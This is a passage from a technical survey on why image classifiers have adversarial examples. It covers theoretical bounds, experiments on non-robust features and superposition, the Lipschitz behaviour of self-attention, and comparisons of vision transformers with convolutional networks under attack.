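Other results concern the space in which images lie. Almost all of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere is close to any given equator. With 150,528 dimensions and a radius of 1, one hemisphere plus a border of width 0.01 covers about 99.995% of the sphere. An isoperimetric inequality extends this to regions of any shape that cover at least half the sphere. So if a classifier assigns at most half the sphere to some class, nearly every point in that class is close to a point with a different label.

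Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar result for the cube of all images with values between 0 and 1. Take any classifier and any class to which it assigns at most half of the cube. Let U be the highest density that the class's images reach, on a scale where images spread evenly over the cube have density 1. With at least the following probability, a random image of the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of ε:

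1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

For evenly spread images, U is 1, and a distance of 1 gives a probability of 99.97%. Spread over a whole photograph, that distance is about two thirds of a step per colour value. Real images are far from evenly spread. If each colour value in a class merely stays within one half of its range, the class fills at most 2⁻¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ of the cube, so U is at least 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸. The formula then guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 129, which is a third of the distance between opposite corners of the cube, or 85 steps per colour value.

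Shafahi and colleagues point out that the guarantee is also weak for ℓ∞ budgets, because the formula stays the same while the budgets of interest are far below 1. At a budget of 8/255, the formula gives a negative number even for evenly spread images. They argue that the main cause of vulnerability is the distribution of the images rather than the number of dimensions. A theorem about every possible classifier would also have to apply to human vision, which easily handles these perturbations.

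A related argument adds noise to images, so it needs no assumptions about where natural images lie. Suppose we add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to copies of an image, and a network misclassifies a share μ of them. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) applies the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which implies that errors making up a given share are hardest to reach when they fill everything on one side of a flat boundary. At least half of the noisy copies must therefore lie within zσ of an error, where z is the number of standard deviations beyond which a normal distribution has a tail of size μ. If σ is 0.1 and the network misclassifies 1% of copies, z is 2.33 and the distance is 0.23, while the noise has a length of about 39. Even a network that rarely errs in noise must therefore have adversarial examples close to most noisy images.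 The result does not explain why the network errs in noise, and it applies to the noisy copies rather than the clean original.

Some arguments tie adversarial examples to ordinary errors or to widely spread classes. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) contrasts these with results that hold even for a classifier with no ordinary errors. If an attacker can move images of two classes onto the same point, no label for that point can be right for both. The share of images for which this is possible sets a lower bound on any classifier's error under attack. This bound should be very low when the allowed changes are small enough that people still see two clearly different objects.

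### Networks with random weights

In the geometric theorems, the vulnerability comes from the images. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) instead makes no assumption about the images and considers networks with random weights. These networks are fully connected, have a fixed number of layers, use ReLU units and give one output whose sign is the label. Each layer must be much narrower than the one before. For any fixed input x with d values, following the gradient flips the label within a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors, with a probability that approaches 1 as d grows.

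Proofs for convolutional networks came later. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proved that random convolutional networks of any width have adversarial examples too, but not at the smallest possible distance. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, February 2026) reduced the distance to the order of ‖x‖/√d for inputs whose values are mostly not close to zero. A single gradient step finds the perturbation with at least 95% probability. The result assumes a fixed depth, layers that do not widen too much from one to the next, and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU but includes its smooth variants.

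Suppose the output at x is at most a in size, the gradient there is at least C in length, and the gradient changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C from x. The slope then stays at 2C/3 or more over that distance, so moving downhill changes the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3. This exceeds a, so the sign flips. The hard part of their proof is showing that random weights meet these three conditions with high probability. The proof in effect makes the linear argument rigorous, because it shows that a random network is close enough to linear over this short distance.

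For a photograph with 150,528 values, 1/√d is 0.26%. DeepFool's perturbations for GoogLeNet averaged 0.19% of the image's length, which is close, but the theorems leave a constant unspecified and so don't predict an exact figure. They also don't cover trained weights. Training can raise the output and flatten the slope, and adversarial training does this well enough that strong attacks can't find an adversarial example for many images. Daniely and Schacham tested networks with two to eight layers, trained to tell even digits from odd ones. For most of 1,000 digits scaled to a length of 28, gradient descent found an adversarial example a few units away. The theorem's unit of distance, ‖x‖/√d, is 1 here, so training had not moved these networks far from the random case.

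### The number of parameters

Bubeck and Sellke, in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), asked how large a network has to be to fit its training data smoothly. They considered N training examples with d values each and a model with p adjustable parameters. If the model fits the labels more closely than the noise in them would allow a perfect predictor to, its Lipschitz constant is at least of the order of

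√(Nd/p)

for inputs scaled to a length of about 1. To have a small Lipschitz constant, a model therefore needs around Nd parameters, far more than the N that can suffice to fit the labels at all. The theorem assumes that the labels contain some randomness and that the inputs spread out in the way isoperimetry requires.

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so Nd is roughly 190 billion. ViT-Base has about 86 million parameters, so the formula gives a Lipschitz constant of about 47, ignoring constants and logarithms. Images probably have far fewer effective dimensions than colour values, which would lower the figure. More importantly, the Lipschitz constant is the steepest rate of change anywhere, so the theorem shows that a small network must be steep somewhere, but not that it is steep near most test images. A large network isn't guaranteed to be smooth either, because ordinary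 training doesn't reward it for using its spare parameters to become smoother.

### Patterns that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the training images. They call any function f that turns an image into a number a feature. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if this average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation of each image:

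average of [ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A useful feature that fails this condition is called non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor robust features over non-robust ones.

A small example shows why a network would pick up such features. Suppose each image is reduced to two independent measurements. The visible one, x₁, averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The faint one, x₂, averages +0.01 and −0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The visible measurement alone classifies 84% of images correctly, while the sign of the best combination, x₁ + 400x₂, classifies nearly 99% correctly. This combined score averages 5 in the first class. Lowering x₂ by 0.02 subtracts 8 from the score, which flips the label of a typical image in that class. The large weight on the faint measurement makes the classifier accurate,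 which is the reason missing from the linear argument.

To find out whether real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to people. They trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, then used PGD to perturb each training image until the network assigned it to the next class in the list, so that cats became "deer" and deer became "dog". They limited each perturbation to an ℓ2 norm of 0.5, which is a little over two steps per colour value if spread evenly. They labelled each perturbed image as the class the network now assigned it, trained a new network from scratch on these images, and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels. In a second version, they picked each target class at random. They repeated both experiments on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

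| Training set | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Nine-class ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class, with that label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class, with that label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The most surprising result is in the bottom row, where the new network classified 43.7% of test images correctly, more than four times the rate of guessing. If it had learned from what people see in the training images, it would have learned to call cats "deer" and got almost every test image wrong. It can only have learned what a deer looks like from the perturbations added to pictures of cats, so these must contain patterns that also occur in real pictures of deer.

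In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from the training data. For each training image, they altered a different, randomly chosen image until the last inner layer of an adversarially trained network responded to both in the same way. They then gave the altered image the training image's label. A network trained in the ordinary way on the altered images was 85.4% accurate on normal test images and 48.2% accurate under attacks that changed each image by at most 0.25 in ℓ2 norm. Ordinary training on the original images gave 4.5% accuracy under the same attacks. The same architecture and training method can therefore produce a robust or a fragile network, depending on the data. But the experiment still relied indirectly on adversarial training, through the network used to alter the images.

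These results are evidence against the idea that adversarial examples come mainly from overfitting, a view Ilyas and colleagues attribute to *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016). On that account, the boundary between classes extends beyond the region where images lie and happens to run close to it. A new network should learn nothing about real images from perturbations that merely cross such a boundary.

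### Replies to the experiment

The journal *Distill* published several replies in August 2019. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the perturbations might also carry faint traces of visible features. He trained a linear classifier on the mislabelled CIFAR-10 images using only features that he could prove were robust. On the random-target set it reached 23.5% accuracy, so leakage explains part of that result. (He compares this with a total of 88%, which is the ImageNet figure; the CIFAR-10 total was 63.3%.) On the next-class set it reached 6.8%, below the 10% expected from guessing, and he found no sign of leakage.

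*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels without any perturbations. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, had it label the 50,000 training images, and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained only on these errors classified 49.7% of test images correctly. Wallace concluded that the labels contain information about the network that produced them. In his set, however, each wrong label reflects something in the image, such as a green background that suggests a frog. In the next-class set, a fixed rule determines the label, so a network trained on the images without their perturbations would learn only the rule.

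Nakkiran (2019) posed a stronger challenge in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He searched for perturbations that fool one network while ten others, trained separately on the same data, still give the correct label. Each step followed the gradient towards the wrong class for the first network and towards the correct class for the other ten. He then tested the perturbations on a new network not used in the search, and repeated the training experiment with them. His ℓ∞ budget was 8/255, and his ℓ2 budget was 2.5, five times the one Ilyas and colleagues used.

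| Perturbations | Fooled the attacked network | Fooled a new network | Accuracy after training on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's search, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Standard PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Nakkiran's search, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

So a network also has adversarial examples that are specific to its own weights, and within these budgets nearly every image has one. Nakkiran built a simple dataset to show how such faults can arise. The images are all-black and all-white squares with slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.9 on these images. Nakkiran also trained a ResNet-18 until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, and a change of 0.01 was then enough to change its prediction on almost every test image. When he stopped training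 before the network had fitted the wrong labels, it was robust. Bubeck and Sellke describe this situation, in which fitting noise forces a network to be steep.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted that both kinds of adversarial example exist. They claimed that repairing faults such as overfitting will not be enough, because standard attacks also exploit features that help with classification. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction and calls examples that depend on one set of weights "adversarial bugs".

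### More features than dimensions

A more recent explanation concerns how networks store features. A layer with n dimensions can hold n features without overlap by giving each its own perpendicular direction. Networks appear to store many more than n by letting the directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. This works because few features are present in any one image, so the overlaps rarely add up.

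An attacker can make them add up. Suppose a layer with two dimensions stores three features along directions 120 degrees apart. Reading the first feature means measuring along its direction, and the other two each contribute minus half their strength:

reading = f₁ − ½f₂ − ½f₃

Raising f₁ by ε and lowering each of the others by ε raises the reading by 2ε, compared with ε without overlap. If the attacker's budget limits the ℓ2 length of the change to the features, overlap multiplies the largest possible rise by √(3/2), or about 1.22. For m evenly spread features in n dimensions, this factor is √(m/n), so it grows as a network represents more features in the same number of dimensions.

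In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress and reconstruct artificial features. They found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features per dimension. One objection is that a network with more features also gives the attacker more features to manipulate, whether or not they overlap. Gorton and Lewis, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), therefore intervened on both superposition and robustness. In toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. In a ResNet-18, they showed only that adversarial training affects superposition, so it remains unclear whether superposition causes the vulnerability of full-sized networks.

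*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) uses artificial data to show that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable. The researchers argue that training data shape how a network arranges its features, so features overlap in similar places in similarly trained networks, which therefore share adversarial examples. They report the same patterns in a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10.

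### Transfer and transformers

Most of these explanations don't predict transfer. The geometric theorems show that each classifier has some error near an image, but not that two classifiers share the same error. Networks with independent random weights should share almost no adversarial examples, because their gradients are almost perpendicular in a space with so many dimensions. A perturbation made for one would affect the other much as noise does. Two trained networks have their data and task in common, so the cause of transfer must lie there.

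Non-robust features meet this requirement and have the best experimental support. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class set made with a ResNet-50. The more an architecture learned from this set, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled it. Five architectures is a small sample, but Nakkiran's perturbations, made without this correlation in mind, also fit it. They don't transfer, and a network learns almost nothing useful from them. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features are small patterns that occur together with visible ones, and reports highly effective targeted transfer attacks based on this idea.

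The explanations are largely compatible. Faint but informative patterns in the data lead a network to put large weights on small signals. Near-linearity lets an attacker use a gradient to find those signals and add them up, and superposition may enlarge the effect inside the network. Overfitting adds faults specific to one network. Only the pockets explanation and the strict form of the linear argument directly conflict with the evidence.

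Two of the theorems apply to transformers unchanged. The cube theorem holds for any rule that assigns labels to images, and the bound on network size depends on the number of parameters, not their arrangement, provided the output varies smoothly with the parameters. These two theorems are also the least informative about any particular trained network. The proofs for random networks cover only fully connected and convolutional layers. Images contain non-robust features regardless of which network is trained on them, but Engstrom and colleagues acknowledge that only certain architectures may be able to learn these features, and their experiment predates the vision transformer.

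The linear argument applies only partly to transformers. The calculation with aligned signs applies exactly to a vision transformer's patch embedding, which is linear. Self-attention is nonlinear because a small change to the input alters both the values and the weights used to average them.

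## How much self-attention can amplify a small change

A perturbation too small to see can change a classification that had a comfortable margin only if the network magnifies its effect on the class scores. The limit of about 790,000 for AlexNet is the product of bounds that Szegedy and colleagues calculated for its layers. A convolutional or fully connected layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, adds a constant vector and usually applies ReLU units. The constant vector cancels when we compare two inputs, and ReLU units never move the results further apart. So the layer magnifies a change by at most ‖W‖, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Max-pooling, which keeps the highest of several neighbouring values, doesn't increase differences either.

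The product leaves out AlexNet's normalisation layers, which have their own constants, but it is already too large to give a useful guarantee. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an image of a panda with a margin of 1.5 would get a certified radius of one or two millionths, thousands of times smaller than one step in a single colour value. A small enough bound would rule out adversarial examples, so Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalising large bounds during training.

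The product can be far too high because the next layer may shrink the direction that one layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies the first of two numbers by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100, but together the layers return every input unchanged.

Each step in a transformer adds its result to the vector it started from, so we also need a rule for sums. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the product rule and also states that the constant of a sum is at most the sum of the constants. A step with constant L therefore contributes a factor of up to 1 + L. ViT-Base has 24 such steps, so even if each had a constant of 1, the bound would be 2²⁴, or about 17 million. We can use this rule only if self-attention has a finite constant.

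### Why dot-product attention has no finite constant

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large, so there is no fixed limit on how much it can amplify a small change. This is because self-attention multiplies inputs by each other to get its scores, then uses the resulting weights to average the inputs again. The softmax that turns scores into weights is not the cause, since Luo and colleagues show that its own Lipschitz constant is ½, half the value some earlier papers gave.

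The proof is easiest to follow when each token is a single number xᵢ. The output for token i is a weighted average of all the tokens:

fᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼxⱼ, where Pᵢⱼ = exp(a·xᵢxⱼ) / Σₖ exp(a·xᵢxₖ)

Here, a is the product of the learned query and key weights. We want to know how fast fᵢ changes with xᵢ, which appears in the formula as a value, a key and a query.

As a value, it contributes its own weight, Pᵢᵢ. As a key, it changes only the token's score against itself, which contributes a·xᵢPᵢᵢ(xᵢ − fᵢ). As a query, it changes every score at once, the jth at the rate a·xⱼ. Softmax responds by raising each weight at the rate Pᵢⱼ·a(xⱼ − fᵢ), so tokens above the average gain weight and those below lose it. Multiplying by xⱼ and adding up gives

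a · (Σⱼ Pᵢⱼxⱼ² − fᵢ²) = a · Varᵢ

where Varᵢ is the variance of the tokens, counted with the attention weights. The full derivative is

∂fᵢ/∂xᵢ = a·Varᵢ + a·xᵢPᵢᵢ(xᵢ − fᵢ) + Pᵢᵢ

When xᵢ is zero, all its scores are zero, so each of the N tokens gets a weight of 1/N. The middle term vanishes and the last is 1/N. The first term equals a times the ordinary variance of the tokens, which grows without limit as the other tokens move apart, so no finite constant can bound the amplification for every input.

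Take three tokens, 0, s and −s, with a = 1. Their variance is 2s²/3, so the first output's sensitivity to the first input is

2s²/3 + 1/3

This is 1 when s = 1 and 67 when s = 10. With s = 10, raising the first input from 0 to 0.01 moves the first output from 0 to about 0.67. The attention weights change only slightly, from a third each to about 0.37 on the token at 10 and 0.30 on the token at −10, but the output moves much more because those two tokens are far apart.

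The high rate doesn't last, though. The table follows the same example, with s = 10, as the first input rises further.

| First input | First output | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 67 |
| 0.1 | 5.8 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 9.9 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 0.009 |

The output is a weighted average of the tokens, so it stays between −10 and 10. Once nearly all the weight is on one token, the variance is close to zero and further changes have almost no effect. A large input spread makes the layer very steep near a tie between tokens and nearly flat elsewhere.

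Kim and colleagues extended the proof to tokens with many entries and to several heads, and found that the result still holds with constant terms added to the queries and keys. When they used an optimiser to search for inputs with the steepest response, the steepness grew without limit, as the theorem predicts.

### Bounds for tokens of limited size

If no token is longer than some length R, dot-product attention does have a finite constant. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, worked out how large it can be for one head and n tokens:

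L ≤ √3 · ‖V‖ · √( ‖A‖²R⁴(n + 1) + n )

V is the value matrix, and A combines the query and key matrices with the division by √d. (The theorem as stated has 4n + 1 in place of n + 1, but its proof gives the smaller figure.) The terms with A come from changes in the weights and the last n from changes in the values, as in the one-dimensional derivative. For large R, the bound grows with the square of the token length and the square root of the number of tokens. In the example with tokens at 0, 10 and −10, the bound is about 346, five times the sensitivity of 67 at that input, because it has to cover every arrangement of three tokens of length at most 10.

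The factor of √n would appear even if the attention weights never changed. Suppose every token puts all its weight on the same token. Moving that token by δ moves all n outputs by δ, and the combined change has a Euclidean length of √n·δ. For a vision transformer with 197 tokens, the factor is about 14. This matters less than the factor suggests, because each output moves by only δ. If the next layer averages the outputs, the average also moves by δ.

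Castin and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the worst case, which shows that it must grow with √n at realistic lengths. Its size is much less certain than its growth. With 197 tokens, a V that leaves vectors unchanged, and ‖A‖R² equal to 100, the worst case lies between 14 and about 2,400, provided A's eigenvalues are similar in size to ‖A‖. A related quantity, computed from those eigenvalues, was between roughly 100 and 1,000 in BERT and GPT-2, two early language models.

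Another approach treats the tokens as a probability distribution and measures the distance between distributions. *A Mathematical Theory of Attention* (2020) used it to derive Lipschitz bounds that also apply to sequences of different lengths. Castin and colleagues give a bound of this kind that doesn't depend on n but grows exponentially with ‖A‖R². At ‖A‖R² = 100, it exceeds e²⁰⁰, a number with 87 digits. They show that growth close to this can occur, but only in astronomically long sequences, with one token at one point and all the others at another.

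These are worst cases over all inputs, and a layer can be much smoother at a particular input. The local Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which the layer magnifies very small changes around a given input. If all tokens are identical and V leaves them unchanged, this constant is 1 for any sequence length. Scaling up almost any set of distinct tokens concentrates each row of attention weights on a single token, as in the table above. The local constant then stays below about ‖V‖√n and no longer grows with R. The exceptions are inputs with exact ties, such as the token at 0 in the example.

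Castin and colleagues measured the local constant on real text. They fed BERT and GPT-2 extracts of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and a collection of news articles, then computed the constant at the inputs to an attention layer. In BERT, and in GPT-2 with random weights, it grew roughly with n^¼, so an extract four times as long had a constant about 1.4 times as high, compared with 2 times as high at the worst-case rate of √n. In the trained GPT-2, the constant could grow faster than √n. This didn't violate the bound, because the magnitude of that model's token vectors also changes as the text gets longer. Castin and colleagues attribute this change to the model's learned position vectors.

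They reached the √n rate in BERT with inputs that put one token vector at one point and all the others at another, with lengths close to those of real token vectors. They fed these inputs directly into the attention layer, so there may be no sentence that produces them. Other inputs may amplify small changes even more, but a gradient search for them did poorly because it kept stopping at local maxima.

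### What layer normalisation changes

Layer normalisation provides the limit R on token length that these bounds require. It brings each token's d entries to mean 0 and variance 1, which gives the token a length of √d, or 27.7 for d = 768. It then multiplies each entry by one learned number and adds another. Castin and colleagues report an average length of 27.7 in the randomly initialised GPT-2, and about 15.5 and 21.5 in the two BERT layers they show, where training has changed the learned numbers. These numbers are fixed once training ends, so token length is bounded for every image or text. The attention layers of a normalised transformer therefore never receive the unbounded inputs in Kim and colleagues' theorem.

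The variance term remains, however. If a token's scores divide the weight evenly between two opposite tokens of length 27.7, the variance along the line joining them is about 768, and A multiplies it as before. Normalisation makes the worst case finite but not necessarily small. Kim and colleagues warn that knowing a constant exists is no help if it may be enormous.

Normalisation can also magnify changes, because it divides a token's entries by their standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.01, a small change to the token comes out about 100 times larger. Implementations add a small number to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. A typical value of 0.000001 limits the magnification to a factor of 1,000 before the learned scaling, and only tokens whose entries are almost equal come near that limit. A bound on the complete step has to include this factor as well as the one for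 attention.

Multiplying the constants across layers makes the bound much larger. If each of ViT-Base's 12 attention steps had a constant of just 14, the bound for the attention steps alone would be (1 + 14)¹², or about 10¹⁴. Researchers who want useful proofs for ordinary transformers therefore track the possible changes around a particular input instead of multiplying constants that hold for every input.

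### Attention based on distance

Kim and colleagues proposed a form of attention that has a finite constant for inputs of any size. In L2 attention, the score depends on the distance between a query and a key:

score = −‖query of i − key of j‖² / √d

For this to work, queries and keys must use the same matrix. With separate matrices, L2 attention has no finite constant either.

The three-token example shows the effect. With all weights equal to 1, the token at 0 gives itself a score of 0 and each of the others a score of −s². Its sensitivity is now

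2·Var + P₁₁, where Var = 2s²e^(−s²) / (1 + 2e^(−s²))

As s grows, the exponential shrinks much faster than s² rises, so the sensitivity peaks at about 1.65, near s = 1.4, and then falls back towards 1. At s = 10 it is almost exactly 1, compared with 67 for dot-product attention. Distant tokens barely affect the average because they have almost no weight.

The proven ℓ2 bound for a full layer grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of tokens. For a layer with ViT-Base's dimensions, it is about 24 times a factor that depends on the weight matrices. Unlike the bound for dot-product attention, it does not depend on R.

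Kim and colleagues tested the design on predicting English text one character at a time. Using the same matrix for queries and keys slightly reduced accuracy. With a fixed learning rate, transformers with ordinary attention failed to train beyond 10 layers, while those with L2 attention trained at 18, the deepest tested. The lowest test losses were 1.017 for ordinary attention and 1.008 for L2 attention. A third version divided the L2 layer's output by its proven bound, so that attention could never magnify a change. It needed 16 layers to reach a loss of 1.029.

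So a different score formula can remove the unbounded term with little loss in performance, at least in small models. The experiments measured prediction, training stability and whether a layer's input can be recovered from its output. They did not test whether a classifier with L2 attention is harder to attack.

### Subtracting one attention map from another

Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, did attack a redesigned attention layer. Differential attention computes two tables of weights, A₁ and A₂, and subtracts part of the second from the first:

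output = (A₁ − λA₂)V

Its designers borrowed the idea from noise cancellation, hoping that irrelevant tokens would receive similar weights in both tables and drop out. One might expect the subtraction to cancel adversarial perturbations too. Takahashi and colleagues point out that this depends on how the two tables respond. If g₁ and g₂ are their gradients with respect to the input, and θ is the angle between them, the difference has a gradient of squared length

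‖g₁‖² + λ²‖g₂‖² − 2λ‖g₁‖‖g₂‖cos θ

Suppose both gradients have length 1 and λ is 0.8, the usual starting value. If they point the same way, the gradient of the difference has length 0.2, so most of the perturbation's effect cancels. The length is 1.28 if they are perpendicular and 1.8 if they point in opposite directions. Takahashi and colleagues argue that training favours opposite directions, because the subtraction sharpens the model's focus only if one table rises where the other falls. They found that the gradients usually pointed in opposing directions in single-layer models trained on CIFAR images.

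They then compared single-layer vision transformers with standard and differential attention, trained on the same images, and counted how often an attack changed the predicted label. The differential models were easier to fool in all of these comparisons. The effect of λ is harder to explain. The table lists the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 1/255 and the gradient length that the formula gives for opposed gradients of length 1.

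| Starting value of λ | Gradient length if opposed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 40.7% |
| 0.7 | 1.70 | 67.7% |
| 0.8 | 1.80 | 85.0% |
| 0.85 | 1.85 | 75.3% |
| 0.9 | 1.90 | 49.6% |
| 0.95 | 1.95 | 41.6% |

The results fit the formula up to a λ of 0.8. Above that, attack success falls by half, although the formula predicts a further rise. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that the model subtracts too much at these higher values. λ also changes during training, so its starting value may not describe the finished model well. λ alone doesn't predict how easily a model is fooled.

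With more layers, differential transformers became harder to fool at a perturbation budget of 1/255 and eventually did better than standard ones, even though the average Lipschitz estimate per layer, a measure of sensitivity, also rose. At 4/255, attacks often succeeded against both. On Tiny ImageNet, four-layer differential models were still easier to fool at 1/255, with attacks succeeding 28.2% of the time compared with 23.1% for standard models, so the depth at which they overtake standard ones may depend on the data.

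Takahashi and colleagues explain the reversal by proposing that each layer cancels part of the perturbation left by the one before. In their theory, a perturbation grows by at most a factor of (αL)^D over D differential layers, where α represents the cancellation, and by at most M^D over D standard layers. Two powers with the same exponent never cross, because the smaller base gives the smaller result at every depth, so these bounds don't support their conclusion that the two must cross at some depth. A reversal requires the factors to change with depth, and they don't derive how that would happen.

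Their comparison of Lipschitz constants is also weaker than it looks. The formal result divides an upper bound for one kind of attention by an upper bound for the other, which doesn't bound the ratio of the true constants. The measured estimates come from random noise, which typically misses the direction in which a network is most sensitive. The attacks are better evidence, but they support only the narrower conclusion that changing the attention formula can make a shallow model easier to fool. In deeper models, the effect depends on the attack budget and the data.

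### From "not Lipschitz" to "easily fooled"

Kim and colleagues' theorem does not imply that transformers are especially easy to fool. The convolutional and fully connected networks in the early attack experiments all had finite Lipschitz constants, but attackers still fooled them with invisible changes because those constants were too large compared with the networks' margins.

The certified radius around an image depends only on the ratio of the classifier's margin to its Lipschitz constant, so the constant means little without the margin. Multiplying all of the classifier's scores by 100 raises both the constant and every margin a hundredfold, but each image keeps the same label and the same distance to the nearest error.

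The theorem also concerns inputs that a trained image classifier doesn't receive, because pixel values have a fixed range and normalisation limits the tokens in every layer. Attention may still be very steep within those limits, but an attacker has to find a change to the image that brings the tokens close to a steep region. After the remaining layers, the effect must still be enough to lower the correct class's score relative to another's. A sharp movement in a direction that has no effect on later layers doesn't change the label. A steep region may also be too narrow to matter, as in the three-token example, where the sensitivity drops from 67 to below 1 before the first input reaches 0.5.

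Sensitivity also depends on training, which a theorem about the attention formula can't cover. Takahashi and colleagues trained their single-layer differential model on adversarial examples with a budget of 1/255, which changed its weights but not its attention formula. The success rate of attacks at that budget fell from 85.0% to 43.0%, although accuracy on unaltered images also fell, from 87.0% to 73.8%.

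The theorem rules out any proof of robustness that relies on one constant for dot-product attention over all possible inputs. It does not give an example of a natural image that a trained transformer misclassifies after a small change. Finding one requires attacking the model itself, and showing that transformers are more fragile than convolutional networks requires running the same attacks on both.

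## Image transformers and convolutional networks under the same attacks

In 2021, soon after the vision transformer appeared, several research groups attacked transformers and convolutional networks (CNNs) side by side. They used similar white-box attacks, mostly on ImageNet, but disagreed about which family was harder to fool. Their rankings cover models released by 2022 and are now out of date. The reasons for the disagreement still matter, because models with different architectures usually also differ in training and size, and the result of a comparison depends on which perturbations the attack allows.

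### Budgets that can and cannot rank networks

*On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) compared transformers with ordinary ResNets and with Big Transfer models, which are ResNets pretrained, like the transformers, on a large image collection. The ℓ∞ budgets were 0.031 for CIFAR-10 and 0.062 for ImageNet, or about 8/255 and 16/255. The Carlini-Wagner attack and a version of projected gradient descent (PGD) that adjusts its own step size each reduced every network to 0% robust accuracy on both datasets. On this evidence, transformers were no more secure than the convolutional networks against an attacker who has the weights.

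The fast gradient sign method gave very different results on ImageNet. It left the largest Big Transfer model with 60.9% robust accuracy, the three transformers with 23% to 30%, and the ResNets with 12% and 18%. PGD reduced that Big Transfer model to 0%, so its lead came from the weakness of the single-step attack.

Networks can't be ranked using a budget at which they all fail. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) used much smaller budgets, starting at 0.001. They attacked publicly available ImageNet models on 1,000 test images with PGD and with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The table gives some of their AutoAttack results, where "extra images" are those used for pretraining before ImageNet.

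| Network | Extra images | Unaltered | Budget 0.001 | Budget 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 14 million | 77.6% | 48.1% | 6.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 14 million | 75.7% | 39.8% | 5.4% |
| ViT-SAM-B/16 | none | 76.7% | 59.8% | 26.0% |
| DeiT-S/16, distilled | none | 79.3% | 43.1% | 3.7% |
| Swin-S/4 | none | 81.8% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | none | 73.8% | 34.5% | 3.8% |
| ConvNeXt-S | none | 82.7% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
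| ResNet-50 (32x4d) | none | 77.6% | 13.2% | 0.2% |
| ResNet-50 (swsl) | 940 million | 81.2% | 8.1% | 0.0% |

The plain transformers in the first four rows have a large lead at a perturbation budget of 0.001. That is only a quarter of one step out of 255, so saving the altered picture as an 8-bit file would erase the perturbation. At 0.01, or two and a half steps, the perturbation is still far too small to see, but the lead disappears because no network kept more than 0.1%.

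Shao and colleagues attribute part of the advantage to attention, but two results in the table are evidence against this. Swin, a transformer that limits attention to small windows of the image, did worse than the ResNet-50 without extra pretraining. MLP-Mixer, which has no attention and combines patches with fixed learned weights, did better than every CNN tested. The networks that did best all cut the image into 16-pixel patches and can combine information from the whole image in the first layer. Other differences between the models could also explain their lead.

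The choice of attack affected the ranking here too. Swin kept 40.0% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD, not far below ViT-B/16's 48.9%, but AutoAttack reduced Swin to 7.9% and ViT-B/16 only to 39.8%.

### Training data, augmentation and size

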